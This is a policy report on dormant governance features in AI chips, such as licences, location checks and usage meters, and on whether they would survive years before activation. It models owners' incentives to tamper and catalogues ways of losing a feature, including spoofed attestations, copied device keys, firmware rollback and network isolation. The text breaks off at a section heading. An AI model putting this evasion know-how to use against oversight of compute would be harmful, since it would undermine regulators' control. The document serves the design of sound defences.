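# Tampering with dormant AI chip governance features before activation

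## What is a dormant chip governance feature, and what must survive for it to work later?

AI accelerators are the processors that companies use to train and run large AI models. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs), which perform many simple calculations at once. A governance feature is circuitry or firmware (the chip's low-level software) that lets someone other than the owner verify or limit what a chip does. Researchers call it a "hardware-enabled mechanism". A dormant feature is present in a sold chip but has no effect until activation, the authorised step that makes it start to report on the chip or restrict it.

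A dormant feature lets a government put the means of control in place before it decides to control anything. But the dormancy period, the time between the chip's sale and the feature's activation, could last years. Throughout it, the chip sits in its owner's building, and the feature does nothing, so nobody would notice if it stopped working. At activation, the government can control only the surviving share, which is the fraction of chips on which the feature still works.

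### Firmware, roots of trust, device keys and fuses

Firmware is software stored on or beside the chip that starts it up and controls it. It sets speeds and voltages, manages memory, and determines which functions the owner's programs can use. Makers update firmware to fix faults, so it can change after the chip is sold, whereas circuitry is fixed at the factory. A governance feature usually needs both a circuit that counts or blocks something and firmware that runs the circuit.

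Since firmware can change, the chip needs a way to refuse versions that its maker never approved. It does this by checking a digital signature, which is a number that only the holder of a secret key can compute for a given message and that anyone with the matching public key can check. When the chip powers on, a small part of it called the root of trust runs first. The root of trust checks the maker's signature on the firmware and lets the firmware run only if the signature is valid. Every other security check depends on the root of trust being correct, but nothing on the chip checks the root of trust.

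The chip also needs a device key, a secret number unique to that chip, which it uses to sign messages. With this key, the chip can produce an attestation, which is a signed report of its identity and the firmware it is running. Someone can check the signature remotely and know which chip sent the report, provided that nobody else has a copy of the key.

One-time fuses store data that must never change. They are microscopic elements in the silicon that the maker can alter electrically once and never restore, so each one holds a permanent 0 or 1. A row of them can record the device key, a fingerprint of the maker's public key, or the oldest firmware version the chip should accept. Fuses can also permanently switch a function on or off. They are a natural place to record that activation has happened, since later firmware could not erase that record.

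Most of this is ordinary commercial technology. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report by the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), lists AMD, Apple, Intel and Nvidia among the firms whose chips already have many of the necessary functions. Apple uses them to keep unauthorised applications off the iPhone, and Google uses them to check remotely that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres. But an AI chip's owner has physical access to it every day, and CNAS acknowledges that makers do not typically build these protections to withstand a well-resourced attacker with such access.

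### Features that could ship switched off

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) surveys candidate mechanisms. The survey came out of an August 2024 workshop of hardware-security, machine-learning and policy researchers, and is not meant to be exhaustive. Any of the following could in principle sit unused in a chip.

- **Operating licences.** An operating licence is a signed, expiring permission that a chip needs in order to run at full capacity. In the design that CNAS sketches, a hardened security module on the chip looks for valid, current firmware and a current licence specific to that chip, and blocks the chip if either is missing. The maker or a regulator renews the licence periodically. In a dormant version the module would be there but would not ask for a licence until activation.
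- **Location checks.** The chip exchanges signed messages with a server at a known place. No signal outruns light, so a round trip of *t* seconds puts the chip at most *c* × *t* / 2 away, where *c* is the speed of light. A reply within 10 milliseconds means that the chip is no more than 1,500 kilometres from the server. The signature ties the reply to that particular chip.
- **Usage meters.** A meter counts the calculations a chip performs, or records other properties of the work, and reports them in signed form. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, required developers to report any system whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations. No single chip comes near that number: 100,000 chips that share the work evenly perform 10²¹ operations each. A regulator has to add up the readings, and every chip that reports nothing leaves a hole in the total.
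- **Limits on links between chips.** Training a leading model requires very fast connections among thousands of accelerators. O'Gara and colleagues suggest encrypting those connections, which would help show which chips form a cluster. If the risks warranted it and regulations authorised it, the same feature could cap how many chips may connect.

The four features differ in how much it matters when a single chip lacks one. If a chip has no location check, it could be anywhere. But a single chip that ignores a limit on links is of little use by itself, because the limit only matters to someone trying to join thousands of chips.

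### Why ship them before anyone needs them

The main argument for developing these features early, made by O'Gara and colleagues, is that nobody today can predict which policies future AI systems will call for, and that changes to AI hardware take long enough to reach commercial production that research on them "cannot be purely reactive". They want technical researchers to build a set of tools that governments and developers can later choose whether to use. CNAS reaches the same conclusion from a policy perspective, arguing that once a mandate has put the features in the most powerful chips, "they need not be used immediately", and they allow a fast response when a threat appears.

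CNAS estimates that leading firms would need between 18 months and 4 years of technical work to make the hardware secure enough. Suppose governments decide after a crisis in January 2031 that they need operating licences. If chip designers start work only then, the first suitable chips appear between the middle of 2032 and the beginning of 2035, and every accelerator sold before then lacks the feature. Those chips keep running for years, and a government that wants to cover them has to find them, buy them back or leave them uncovered. If the feature had shipped in every chip from January 2027, an order in 2031 could cover four years of sales immediately.

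The industry's structure makes an early mandate more plausible. A handful of firms design and fabricate nearly all of these chips, most of them in the United States and allied countries. O'Gara and colleagues cite a figure that high-end data-centre AI chips made up less than 0.00025 per cent of all chips produced as of 2023, or fewer than one in 400,000, so a rule can target them without affecting the rest of the electronics trade. Chip firms might also benefit, because regulators who trust the features have less reason to extend export controls to more countries. A firm could also use the features to enforce its own terms of service, for instance against customers who build AI clusters out of cheaper gaming chips.

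One objection is that a supervision tool already built into every chip makes surveillance easier for a government that wants it. O'Gara and colleagues acknowledge this risk and want to contain it with privacy protections and rules on who may see what. The argument from lead times is also weaker for features that need only firmware. CNAS proposes delivering early versions of an operating licence to exported chips as a firmware update, with no new silicon. That would reach some of the chips already in use, but only if their owners install the update.

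The larger problem is that a feature installed before sale may not be available later. Both works take tampering seriously. O'Gara and colleagues list attackers up to the level of states among the open challenges, and CNAS wants ownership records and, where required, inspections to accompany the features. But the case for shipping early depends on the feature still being there years after the sale, and that case is much weaker if the chip's holder can secretly disable it.

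### What has to hold when the order comes

We have to assume that some body, perhaps the maker or a regulator, holds the key that signs activation orders and is legally allowed to issue them. The feature will then work only if five conditions hold on each chip.

1. The circuit is intact. The parts that meter, limit or block are still there and still connect to the parts they govern.
2. The firmware is genuine and can take an update. The chip runs code that its maker signed, and will accept the new version that activation may require.
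3. The keys are secret. Nobody has copied the device key, the maker's signing key or the key that signs activation orders.
4. The order reaches the chip, across whatever networks and changes of ownership lie between.
5. The chip obeys. It checks the order, switches the feature on, and from then on behaves differently.

An imaginary accelerator leaves the factory in January 2027. Its maker has stored a device key and a fingerprint of the maker's public key in its fuses. It contains a usage meter and a licence check, both switched off. A cloud company abroad buys it with several thousand others, runs it for two and a half years, and sells it to a smaller firm in another country. In January 2031 the authority orders activation. The maker sends out new firmware with the signed order, the new owner's servers pass both to the chip, and the chip's root of trust confirms that the signatures are valid.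 The firmware turns on the meter and the licence check, and the chip confirms the change with an attestation signed with its device key. From that day, the chip slows down unless it receives a new licence every month.

Each link can fail while the others hold. If the meter's circuit no longer works, the firmware will have no working meter to switch on. The chip will keep calculating while the reported total stays at zero.

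A firmware problem may prevent the chip from reading the order. The chip might be running code that the maker never signed, or it might still be running the January 2027 version, which has no instructions for this kind of order. The second case requires no bad intent, since operators often leave stable machines alone and could go four years without updating the firmware.

A copied device key is worse than a missing confirmation, because another machine can use the key to sign the confirmation in the chip's name. The authority would then record the feature as active and the owner as compliant while the real chip runs without limits. A leak of the maker's signing key would do wider damage, because every chip of that model would accept forged firmware as genuine.

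The order may also never reach the chip. The second owner may run the chip on a network with no outside connection, or the maker and the authority may not know who the second owner is. CNAS considers a system for tracking who owns data-centre AI chips necessary to support any feature of this type. Such a system would have to detect events like a resale abroad after two and a half years.

Even a chip that receives a valid order may fail to act on it. An expiring licence limits a chip only if the chip can track the date, and O'Gara and colleagues include real-time clocks and a secure power source among the components that governance features may need. If the imaginary chip's clock stopped in 2029, the chip's first monthly licence might never expire.

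Most of these failures look the same to the authority. Whether the cause is a dead circuit, old firmware or an unplugged cable, it receives no confirmation. It has even less evidence before it orders activation, because a chip with a working dormant feature does the same work at the same speed as a chip without one.

The chain also has simple arithmetic. Write *p*₁ for the fraction of chips that meet the first condition, *p*₂ for the fraction of those that also meet the second, and so on. The surviving share is then

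*S* = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃ × *p*₄ × *p*₅.

As an illustration, if each of the five conditions holds on 99 per cent of the chips that met the earlier ones, *S* is about 95 per cent. If each holds on 95 per cent, *S* falls to 77 per cent, and at 90 per cent it falls to 59 per cent. If four conditions hold at 99 per cent and one at 50 per cent, *S* is 48 per cent, however well the designers protected the circuit.

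The formula does not show the important difference between failures that affect single chips and those that affect every chip of a model. Circuit damage happens chip by chip, so a 5 per cent loss means that the feature fails on 5 chips in 100. All chips of a model share the maker's signing key, so a 5 per cent chance that the key leaks during the dormancy period is a 5 per cent chance that the authority can no longer rely on any of them. Inspecting a sample of chips in 2029 would reveal little about that risk, even if they all looked healthy.

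### Legislation as of December 2026

Based on the wording available so far, neither the Chip Security Act nor the AI Kill Switch Act, the two most concrete proposals in Congress, would require a dormant feature.

The Chip Security Act, an anti-smuggling bill, was introduced in May 2025 and passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to American Compass, a conservative policy group that campaigns for it. Its supporters have since tried to attach it to the National Defense Authorization Act, a defence bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. In August, Semafor reported that the White House opposed the Chip Security Act and two companion bills on sales of advanced chips and of chipmaking equipment. Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the chip measures on 3 December, which removed the last obstacle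 in the negotiations, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), relaying Politico. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) also describes Scott as the final lawmaker whose approval the three bills needed. As of 4 December, the negotiators had not yet released the text of the defence package.

The best guide to what it may contain is the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), a version dated 28 June that Representative Bill Huizenga offered for the House defence bill. It would give the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced data-centre chips that go abroad, so that someone can verify whether smugglers have diverted them. The mechanism need not be in the chip. Commerce could accept periodic on-site audits, or periodic statements by a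 reliable company that all its chips are accounted for. It could also accept location checks that rely on secure software or firmware and a server at a known place. These checks would operate from the start, so even the most technical option is not dormant.

The same text explicitly does not direct Commerce to require mechanisms that may hinder a chip's functions, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism", or location checks that need physical changes to hardware. The first exclusion would cover an operating licence that lay dormant until an emergency, and the second would cover a new location circuit. On a plain reading, though, these exclusions do not forbid Commerce from going further by choice. The text does not apply to chips inside the United States. Within two years of enactment, and annually for three years after that, Commerce would have to study stronger mechanisms, and it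 could make them compulsory within two years of finishing a study. For a law enacted in December 2026, the first such requirement could come as late as the end of 2030. Each study would have to estimate the cost of tampering with the chips or disabling them at scale, which would be especially useful to anyone planning a dormant feature.

The bill has also become less demanding. The March committee version, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), required Commerce to impose the mechanisms "to the maximum extent practicable". The June wording requires this only to the extent that Commerce itself recommends it to Congress.

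Whether chip firms can build even this much is disputed, at least in public. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, recalled Nvidia's representatives telling him in private, "yeah, of course we can do this," according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which relays an interview in MIT Technology Review. This account rests on one legislator's memory of technical talks. Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to the magazine's request for comment. Its later conduct fits Foster's account, however. On 30 November Nvidia announced that "neocloud" customers outside the United States, which are companies that rent out AI computing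 power, must adopt its Fleet Intelligence software, and Faisal reports that the software can track processors for US government audits. This evidence concerns only software that reports a chip's location, so it does not show that a switched-off circuit would survive four years with an owner who wants to remove it.

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would place a shutdown duty on companies that run AI models, but it contains no requirement for chips. The U.S. House of Representatives received the bill, by Representative Ted Lieu, as H.R. 9917 on 23 July. It covers companies that earn at least $500 million a year from AI systems whose development used more than $100 million worth of computing power. They would have to keep the ability to stop a system from running, cut off its users and shut it down, and the Secretary of Homeland Security could order them to do so after a serious incident. A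 company that defied such an order would risk a penalty of up to $20 million a day. Companies could meet the duty through ordinary control over their own servers.

Analysts at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology list three more initiatives of this kind: Senate bill S. 5417, a House bill from Representative Tom Kean, and an executive order that California Governor Gavin Newsom issued on 18 September. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) describes their common aim as interrupting an AI system's operation quickly, which is possible at many levels, from network addresses to the power supply of a single chip or a whole data centre. Cutting the power to a chip requires access to the building but does not depend on any governance feature in the chip.

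The proposal closest to the kind of governance feature described here is not yet a bill. Foster told MIT Technology Review of plans to introduce stricter legislation in 2027, under which an advanced GPU would need a licence to operate and someone would verify the licence before the chip could connect. This operating licence would apply from the first day of use, so an owner would have no dormancy period to exploit.

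## Why would an owner disable a feature that does nothing yet, and in what ways could it be lost?

An owner gains nothing today by disabling a dormant feature, because the chip already runs at full speed. An owner would do it only because of what they expect or suspect will happen in later years.

### Insurance, suspicion and resale value

A cloud company that buys 10,000 accelerators counts on several years of rental income from them, and activation of the governance feature could reduce that income at a time the company cannot predict. O'Gara and colleagues describe an operating licence that covers a fixed amount of computing work. Once a chip has done that work, it shuts down or runs at reduced capacity until its operator obtains another licence. The licensing authority may not issue one if it has quarrelled with the operator's government in the meantime. Disabling the feature early is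 a small, certain expense that protects the owner against a possible large loss later.

Owners have a recent example of an optional control becoming compulsory. Nvidia introduced its Fleet Intelligence software in 2025 as a tool customers could use to prove the identity and location of their chips. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the software covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs by the time Nvidia made it compulsory for foreign neoclouds. The tool was never secret, and *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that Nvidia gives it away free to help combat smuggling. Still, a foreign cloud company that watched this happen could sensibly think it more likely that someone will one day activate a licence check.

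An owner may also doubt that the feature is off, because they cannot tell from the chip's behaviour whether someone is using it to spy. Even if it is off, a criminal or a hostile state might steal the key that signs activation orders and use it to shut down the owner's machines. An owner with these fears has reason to want the feature gone even if they don't plan to break any rules.

An owner who does not expect activation might still disable the feature to sell the chip for more. Suppose activation would cost whoever holds the chip $20,000. A seller who puts the chance at 1 per cent has an expected loss of $200. A buyer in a country that may soon face restrictions might put it at 50 per cent, and would then pay up to $10,000 extra for a chip that nobody can restrict. But a seller can falsely claim to have removed the feature, and the buyer cannot easily tell, which would reduce the premium.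 This argument is based on incentives, not on resale price data.

### China's questioning of Nvidia

Suspicion of such features has already disrupted sales of Nvidia's H20, an accelerator designed to comply with US export rules, although Nvidia denies that the chip contains one. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain "backdoor safety risks" in the H20. A backdoor is a hidden way for someone other than the owner to enter or control a device. Tang (2025), in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang hauled before China’s cyber cops*, reported that the Trump administration had blocked H20 sales in April and lifted the block about two weeks before the summons. Nvidia had expected to sell hundreds of thousands more of the chips in China.

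China's cyberspace regulator gave two main reasons for summoning Nvidia over the H20 chip. US lawmakers had called for tracking functions on exported chips, and unnamed US experts had said that Nvidia's technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely was already mature. The lawmakers' proposal, the Chip Security Act, had not yet advanced in Congress, and neither reason involved a test of an H20. Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks*, which translates the regulator's statement, lists the three Chinese laws the regulator invoked, on cybersecurity, data security and personal information. The regulator also demanded supporting documents from Nvidia, according to Xinhua's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025).

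Nvidia replied that its chips have no backdoors "that would give anyone a remote way to access or control them". Within a week its chief security officer, David Reber Jr., a former US government cybersecurity official (MLex, *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors*, 2025), published a longer defence. In Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, he denies that such controls exist and argues that nobody should build them. His main argument is that a hardwired control is a single point of failure, because whoever finds a way to use it can use it on every chip, and the owner cannot remove it. He cites as a precedent the Clipper chip, an encryption chip that the US government introduced in 1993 with a means of access for itself. Researchers then found serious flaws in it. Nvidia did not object to optional software that runs with the user's knowledge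 and consent. About sixteen months later, the company made its own location software compulsory for some customers, which weakens its contrast between hardwired controls and optional software, although the location software is neither hardwired nor a kill switch.

No test result in this public exchange supports the regulator's suspicion. But a manufacturer's assurance cannot prove that a hidden function is absent, and Beijing did not treat the assurance as settling the matter. By 12 August, Chinese authorities had sent notices to a range of companies discouraging use of the H20, most strongly for government and national security work, according to people familiar with the matter cited in Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025). The notices are evidence that suspicion reduces sales, but because they concerned whether to use the chips at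 all, they do not show whether a suspicious owner who had already bought the chips would tamper with them.

If Nvidia shipped dormant features, it could no longer make this denial. It would have to tell customers that the control exists, that it is off, and that only a named authority can turn it on. CNAS thinks governance features can work this way, without secret monitoring or backdoors. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose open designs and an international review in which the designers justify every choice. But they expect that some states would still suspect a subtle flaw, and they mention speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards. They write that the most suspicious states may accept only a new design that those states helped develop. Those states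 would distrust chips of an older design throughout the dormancy period.

### When tampering pays

A simple calculation brings these motives together. Let *p* be the owner's estimate of the chance that activation comes while the owner still holds the chip, and *L* the loss per chip if it does. Let *c* be the cost of tampering per chip, *q* the chance that someone detects the tampering, and *F* the penalty per chip. Tampering then pays if

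*pL* > *c* + *qF*.

With invented but plausible values of *p* = 0.1, *L* = $20,000, *c* = $500 and *F* = $30,000, the expected loss from activation is $2,000. Tampering costs $500 plus the expected penalty, so it loses money once the expected penalty exceeds $1,500, which happens when *q* is above 1,500 / 30,000, or 5 per cent. If nobody checks the chips, *q* is zero and tampering saves the owner an expected $1,500 per chip.

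The owner's expectation of activation matters a great deal, as the same numbers with different values of *p* show.

| Chance of activation (*p*) | Expected loss (*pL*) | Detection chance needed to deter |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $200 | None; tampering costs more than it saves |
| 2.5% | $500 | None; the owner breaks even |
| 10% | $2,000 | 5% |
| 30% | $6,000 | 18% |
| 50% | $10,000 | 32% |

A level of checking that deters owners in a quiet year may therefore fail in a tense one.

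The formula compares tampering with doing nothing, but an owner can also wait and tamper only if the order comes. Waiting gives the owner a 90 per cent chance of never having to spend the $500, but people will be watching for tampering after the order. If tampering still costs $500 then, but the chance of detection has risen to 50 per cent, the owner faces that $500 plus an expected penalty of $15,000. The probability of the order is 0.1, so waiting has an expected cost of $1,550. Tampering during the dormancy period, with no checks, costs $500. With these numbers, early tampering is cheaper whenever the chance of detection after activation is above 15 per cent. An authority that plans strict enforcement after activation and none before it therefore gives owners a reason to tamper early.

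*q* is easy to overestimate. Stanciuc reports that Nvidia intends to keep checking customers' sites after shipment, but the purpose is to confirm that chips are where the rules permit. Counting 1,000 chips in the right building doesn't show whether a switched-off circuit in them still works. Predictable visits are also less useful than surprise ones, because an owner who knows the date can move altered chips elsewhere before the auditors arrive. Rehman, who writes as a layperson, points out that the March version of the Chip Security Act refers to "periodic" audits and does not require them to be random or at short notice.

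Someone must also be able to impose the penalty *F*. A government can fine an owner only if a law forbids tampering with a feature that is not yet in use, and only if the owner or its assets are within reach. Commercial penalties can work without a court. In Southeast Asia, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, cloud providers must reportedly join Nvidia's monitoring programme to qualify for official partner status. Losing that status would hurt a company that wants to buy the next generation of chips, but it would matter little to a buyer who got the chips from a smuggler.

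### How far the owner will go

Designers cannot know *c* and *F* for every future owner, so CNAS defines three adversary settings in which a governance feature may have to work. An adversary is anyone who tries to circumvent the feature, including an ordinary company that wants to evade a regulation. O'Gara and colleagues, who adopt the same settings, note that treating the user as a possible attacker is unusual in chip security, which has mostly protected users from outsiders.

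In a minimally adversarial setting, owners spend little on attacks and strongly want to avoid being caught. A large cloud company in a country allied with the authority might be such an owner. If caught, it would lose contracts and damage its reputation as well as pay any fine, so *F* is high and even rare checks may be enough to deter tampering.

In a covertly adversarial setting, owners will spend substantial sums but still want to stay hidden, as a company might if it secretly trains models for a military customer. A real chance of detection can deter such an owner even where a higher *c* might not. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) therefore recommends tamper-evident protection against covert adversaries, so that an inspector can see what the owner has done.

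In an openly adversarial setting, owners will spend very large sums and do not care who finds out. A government that has left an agreement and kept the chips would be in this position. For such an owner, *qF* is zero however often inspectors come, because the penalty has no force, so only *c* remains. Petrie and Aarne propose tamper-responsive protection that permanently disables the accelerator before the attacker can get around the feature, which in effect adds the chip's value to the cost of a failed attempt.

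A long dormancy period makes it hard to choose between these protections, because the chip's owner or the owner's attitude may change after the sale. The imaginary accelerator sold in January 2027 had two owners before the order came, of whom the first might be minimally adversarial and the second covertly adversarial. If the second owner's government then takes over the data centre, the setting becomes openly adversarial, but the chip still has only the protection that its designers chose before 2027. The authority may also be unable to tell the settings apart during the dormancy period, since a government that plans to defy the order doesn't need to say so in advance.

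### Seven ways to lose a feature

The authority needs to know whether a feature is missing, whether it can be restored, and whether its loss on one chip means that thousands of others have lost it too. The table sorts the possible losses by their effect and relates each to the five conditions for activation: an intact circuit, genuine firmware that can take an update, secret keys, an order that reaches the chip, and a chip that carries out the order.

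| Loss | Condition that fails | Can the authority reverse it? | How it spreads | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removed: the circuit is gone or no longer connected | Intact circuit | No, unless it was on a replaceable part | Chip by chip | Physical marks on the chip or board |
| Disabled: the circuit is there, but firmware or settings keep it from acting | Genuine firmware, or obedience | Often, by restoring the firmware | Across a fleet, once a method exists | A wrong entry in an attestation, if the root of trust still works |
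| Spoofed: the authority receives false reports | Secret keys, or an intact circuit if a meter reads low | Not for a copied key, which the authority can only stop trusting | Chip by chip for device keys; a whole model for the maker's key | Little, apart from reports that contradict each other |
| Cut off from the activation message | Order reaches the chip | Yes, by reconnecting the chip | Site by site | Silence |
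| Held on old firmware | Firmware that can take an update | Usually, by updating | Across a fleet | The version number in an attestation |
| Moved to an unknown site | Order reaches the chip | Yes, if someone finds the chip | Shipment by shipment | A gap in ownership records |
| Failed innocently, through age or neglect | Any except secret keys | Yes for old firmware, no for worn-out parts | Single chips, batches or fleets | Often the same as for tampering |

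Neither a disabled feature nor a removed one will act, but a disabled one may be recoverable. If the circuit is intact and only the firmware is wrong, genuine firmware may restore the feature, provided the authority can make the owner install it. If the circuit is missing from the silicon, the authority has to replace the chip or control it by some other means.

Spoofing can involve more than falsely confirming activation. O'Gara and colleagues give the example of an owner copying a device key into a second chip, which can then answer location checks from a permitted country while the first chip runs elsewhere. They also list meters that under-report a chip's work. Such a meter produces a false reading even though the device key may still be secret and the signature on the reading valid.

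An owner can cut thousands of chips off from the network without touching them by changing a building's connections, and can reverse the change the same day. Some operators also have good reasons to isolate their chips. O'Gara and colleagues note that some data centres may keep their networks separate from the internet for security, and they treat the conflict between this practice and remote location checks as an open research question. A company that isolates its chips to protect its models from theft would look the same as one that does so to avoid an activation order.

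An owner can also keep a chip on old firmware. Many chips have rollback protection, which Petrie and Aarne describe as a rule that the chip runs only firmware with a version number above a value in its secure memory. This prevents an owner from going back to an earlier version but doesn't force an update, so a chip that has never been updated can run its original firmware indefinitely. The security module that CNAS proposes would prevent this by blocking any chip whose firmware is out of date. But that module would have to work from the day of sale, so the dormant feature would depend on another feature that is already active.

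Aarne and Petrie list the diversion of chips to a secret data centre separately from tampering in a known one. The distinction is useful because a diverted chip may have an intact feature that no activation order ever reaches. Its owner can also tamper with it more freely, because no inspector will come and *q* is close to zero. Aarne and Petrie also list a compromised manufacturing process, which would make the feature defective from the start. Every check during the dormancy period would then compare the chips with a faulty original.

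O'Gara and colleagues note that AI chips and network equipment in big clusters fail often enough that operators must replace units periodically. Parts of the governance feature, such as a clock or a cell of secure memory, can also fail without tampering. An owner who has tampered can therefore blame an ordinary fault. Suppose that 2 per cent of chips fail a check through age and another 1 per cent because of tampering. A failure is then twice as likely to come from age as from tampering, and few courts would punish an owner on that evidence. For deterrence, *q* has to be the chance that someone both finds the tampering and proves it. If the authority can prove only one in three of the cases it finds, the 5 per cent chance of detection needed in the earlier example rises to 15 per cent.

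### Firmware compared with circuitry

The cost *c* depends heavily on where the feature sits. Petrie and Aarne compare four options: ordinary software, firmware, hardware added to a finished accelerator, and hardware built into the accelerator. An owner can easily change or replace ordinary software. Firmware is harder to change because of the signature check at start-up, but this check does not stop every attacker with physical access. An added component may be easier to separate from the accelerator. Circuitry on the main chip is hardest to reach because its signals never leave the silicon. Making the control part of the same printed pattern as the processor also protects the supply chain, because nobody can divert a batch of chips before the control goes in.

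The options also differ in how much of their cost is development and how much is applying the method to each chip. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a method against firmware costs $3 million to develop and $50 per chip to apply, while a method against circuitry costs $300,000 to develop and $1,500 per chip. For an owner of 1,000 chips, the average cost per chip is $3,050 for firmware and $1,800 for circuitry. For an owner of 10,000 chips, it is $350 and $1,530. If the expected loss is $2,000 per chip and there are no checks, only the circuit method is worthwhile for the smaller owner. Both are worthwhile for the larger owner, but attacking the firmware saves $1,180 per chip. A firmware method may also pass from one owner to another, which would spread the development cost over every chip of that model. This is why Petrie and Aarne want full security against attacks that need no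 physical intrusion, which an attacker can repeat at scale, and ask only for resistance to intrusive ones.

Firmware is easier to repair because the maker can issue an update after the sale to fix a weakness. But the owners who exploited the weakness have the least reason to install the update.

An owner can defeat some features without altering every chip. O'Gara and colleagues warn that a limit on links between chips could fail if a small number of compromised devices carried data between clusters that are supposed to be separate. Even an expensive physical method could then cost little relative to the computing power it frees. An operating licence is stronger in this respect, since an owner who wants 10,000 unlicensed chips has to defeat the feature on every one.

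Deep integration also creates a problem for honest owners. Petrie and Aarne note that it makes external audits harder, and an owner who cannot have the feature audited has more reason to suspect a backdoor. They suggest putting the feature in a separate block of the chip whose design anyone can inspect. That might reduce the motive to tamper, but it would also reveal the feature's location to an attacker.

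### Why many owners might leave it alone

All this could overstate the danger, because many owners would have no reason to tamper under the same formula. With no checks and the numbers above, tampering is worthwhile only if the owner thinks activation is more than 2.5 per cent likely. An American cloud company could easily think it less likely than that, since even the Chip Security Act, in its June wording, would not apply to its domestic chips.

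Chips also lose value quickly. Petrie and Aarne, drawing on an analysis by the research group Epoch AI, estimate that a generation of accelerators stops being useful for the most advanced AI development 2.7 to 3.9 years after its successor appears. If the loss from activation has fallen from $20,000 to $4,000 by then, a 10 per cent chance of activation means an expected loss of only $400, less than the cost of tampering. That period would be longer if computing power grew more slowly, and a chip too old to train a leading model can still run smaller ones. Even so, an owner who plans to sell or scrap a chip in three years has little reason to worry about an activation order in the fourth, unless buyers pay more for an altered chip.

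Physical tampering can also ruin the chip. If the chip is worth $30,000 and the chance of ruining it is 5 per cent, the expected loss is $1,500. Added to the $500 cost, that cancels the whole benefit in the example, even without an inspector or a fine. The company may also lose the maker's support if it needs a repair, and if it borrowed money to buy its accelerators, it may have to answer to its lender.

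These are good reasons to doubt that most owners would tamper in a quiet period, but weaker reasons to expect the feature to work when the authority needs it. Owners' expectations can change within weeks of a crisis, before any order has gone out, and the owners who expect restrictions are likely to be the ones a government wants to restrict. In a hypothetical case with no checks, 100 owners have 1,000 chips each. Ninety-five of them put the chance of activation at 1 per cent and do nothing, while five put it at 50 per cent and tamper with all their chips. If nothing else fails, the feature still works on 95 per cent of the chips. But if those five owners were the reason for the order, it works on none of the chips the authority set out to control.

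## What happened to other built-in controls that went unchecked for years?

No authority has yet ordered the activation of a dormant feature in AI chips, so nobody knows what share of these features would still work. The nearest evidence comes from other built-in controls that people could neglect, bypass or remove for years. Five are documented well enough to be useful: a national alert system, the launch locks on nuclear missiles, the emission controls on diesel pickups, a limiter on graphics cards, and an encryption chip designed to give police access.

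### An alert that failed by accident

The Emergency Alert System (EAS) lets the US President speak live to the whole country through radio, television and cable during a catastrophe. Stations must keep the equipment ready, but as of 2013 no President had used it. On 9 November 2011, two federal agencies triggered it nationally for the first time, 48 years after the launch of its predecessor. According to the Federal Communications Commission's *Strengthening the Emergency Alert System (EAS)* (2013), broadcasters and cable facilities reported receiving the alert in 13,661 of 16,731 filings (82 per cent) and not receiving it in the other 3,070.

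Nobody gained from these failures, and they happened despite regular testing. Stations ran weekly and monthly tests, and the Federal Emergency Management Agency regularly tested its own link to the main stations. But the routine tests covered only parts of the chain and used prerecorded messages, whereas a presidential alert has to open a live audio feed. The most important function had therefore never run from end to end. When it did, operators made mistakes, some equipment rejected the location code that the test used, and a fault near the top of the network sent duplicate alert tones to the stations below.

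Results also varied widely by region. Broadcasters in Texas informally reported that only 22 of their 1,252 participating stations missed the alert, while most participants in Oregon could not broadcast it in full because the station that many of them relied on cut it off partway. A sample from Texas alone would have suggested a national failure rate below 2 per cent.

If anything, the 82 per cent figure overstates the system's reliability. The agencies spent about two years preparing, announced the date five months ahead and sent out handbooks, whereas a real emergency would have come without notice. Many participants also never filed a report. For a chip feature with five conditions for activation, roughly 82 per cent of units would activate if each condition held on 96 per cent of the units that met the earlier ones.

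Repeated national tests of the Emergency Alert System (EAS) seem to have helped. In 2018, 95.5 per cent of participants received the alert, according to TV Technology's *Nationwide EAS Test Results Reveal Strong TV/Cable Participation*. The share fell to 89.3 per cent in 2021 and rose to 96.6 per cent in 2023, when the agencies sent the alert by a more resilient digital route, according to *FCC Releases October 2023 National EAS Test Report* (2024). The success rate for passing the alert on was lower, at 93.6 per cent, so some stations received the alert but did not pass it on.

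The FCC and FEMA did not test the Emergency Alert System nationwide again until 17 November 2026, three years after the 2023 test (Coats, *FCC, FEMA Set First Nationwide EAS Test Since 2023*, 2026). Early reports describe no major problems (Langan, *Nationwide EAS Test Runs Without Major Hiccups*, 2026), but participants have until 4 January 2027 to file detailed data (EconoTimes, *FCC System Records Nov. 17 EAS Test as Conducted*, 2026). If AI chips failed at the same rate as stations did in 2023, 3,400 out of 100,000 chips would not respond to an activation order even without tampering, and an owner who had tampered with chips could pass them off as ordinary failures.

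### Launch locks that may never have locked

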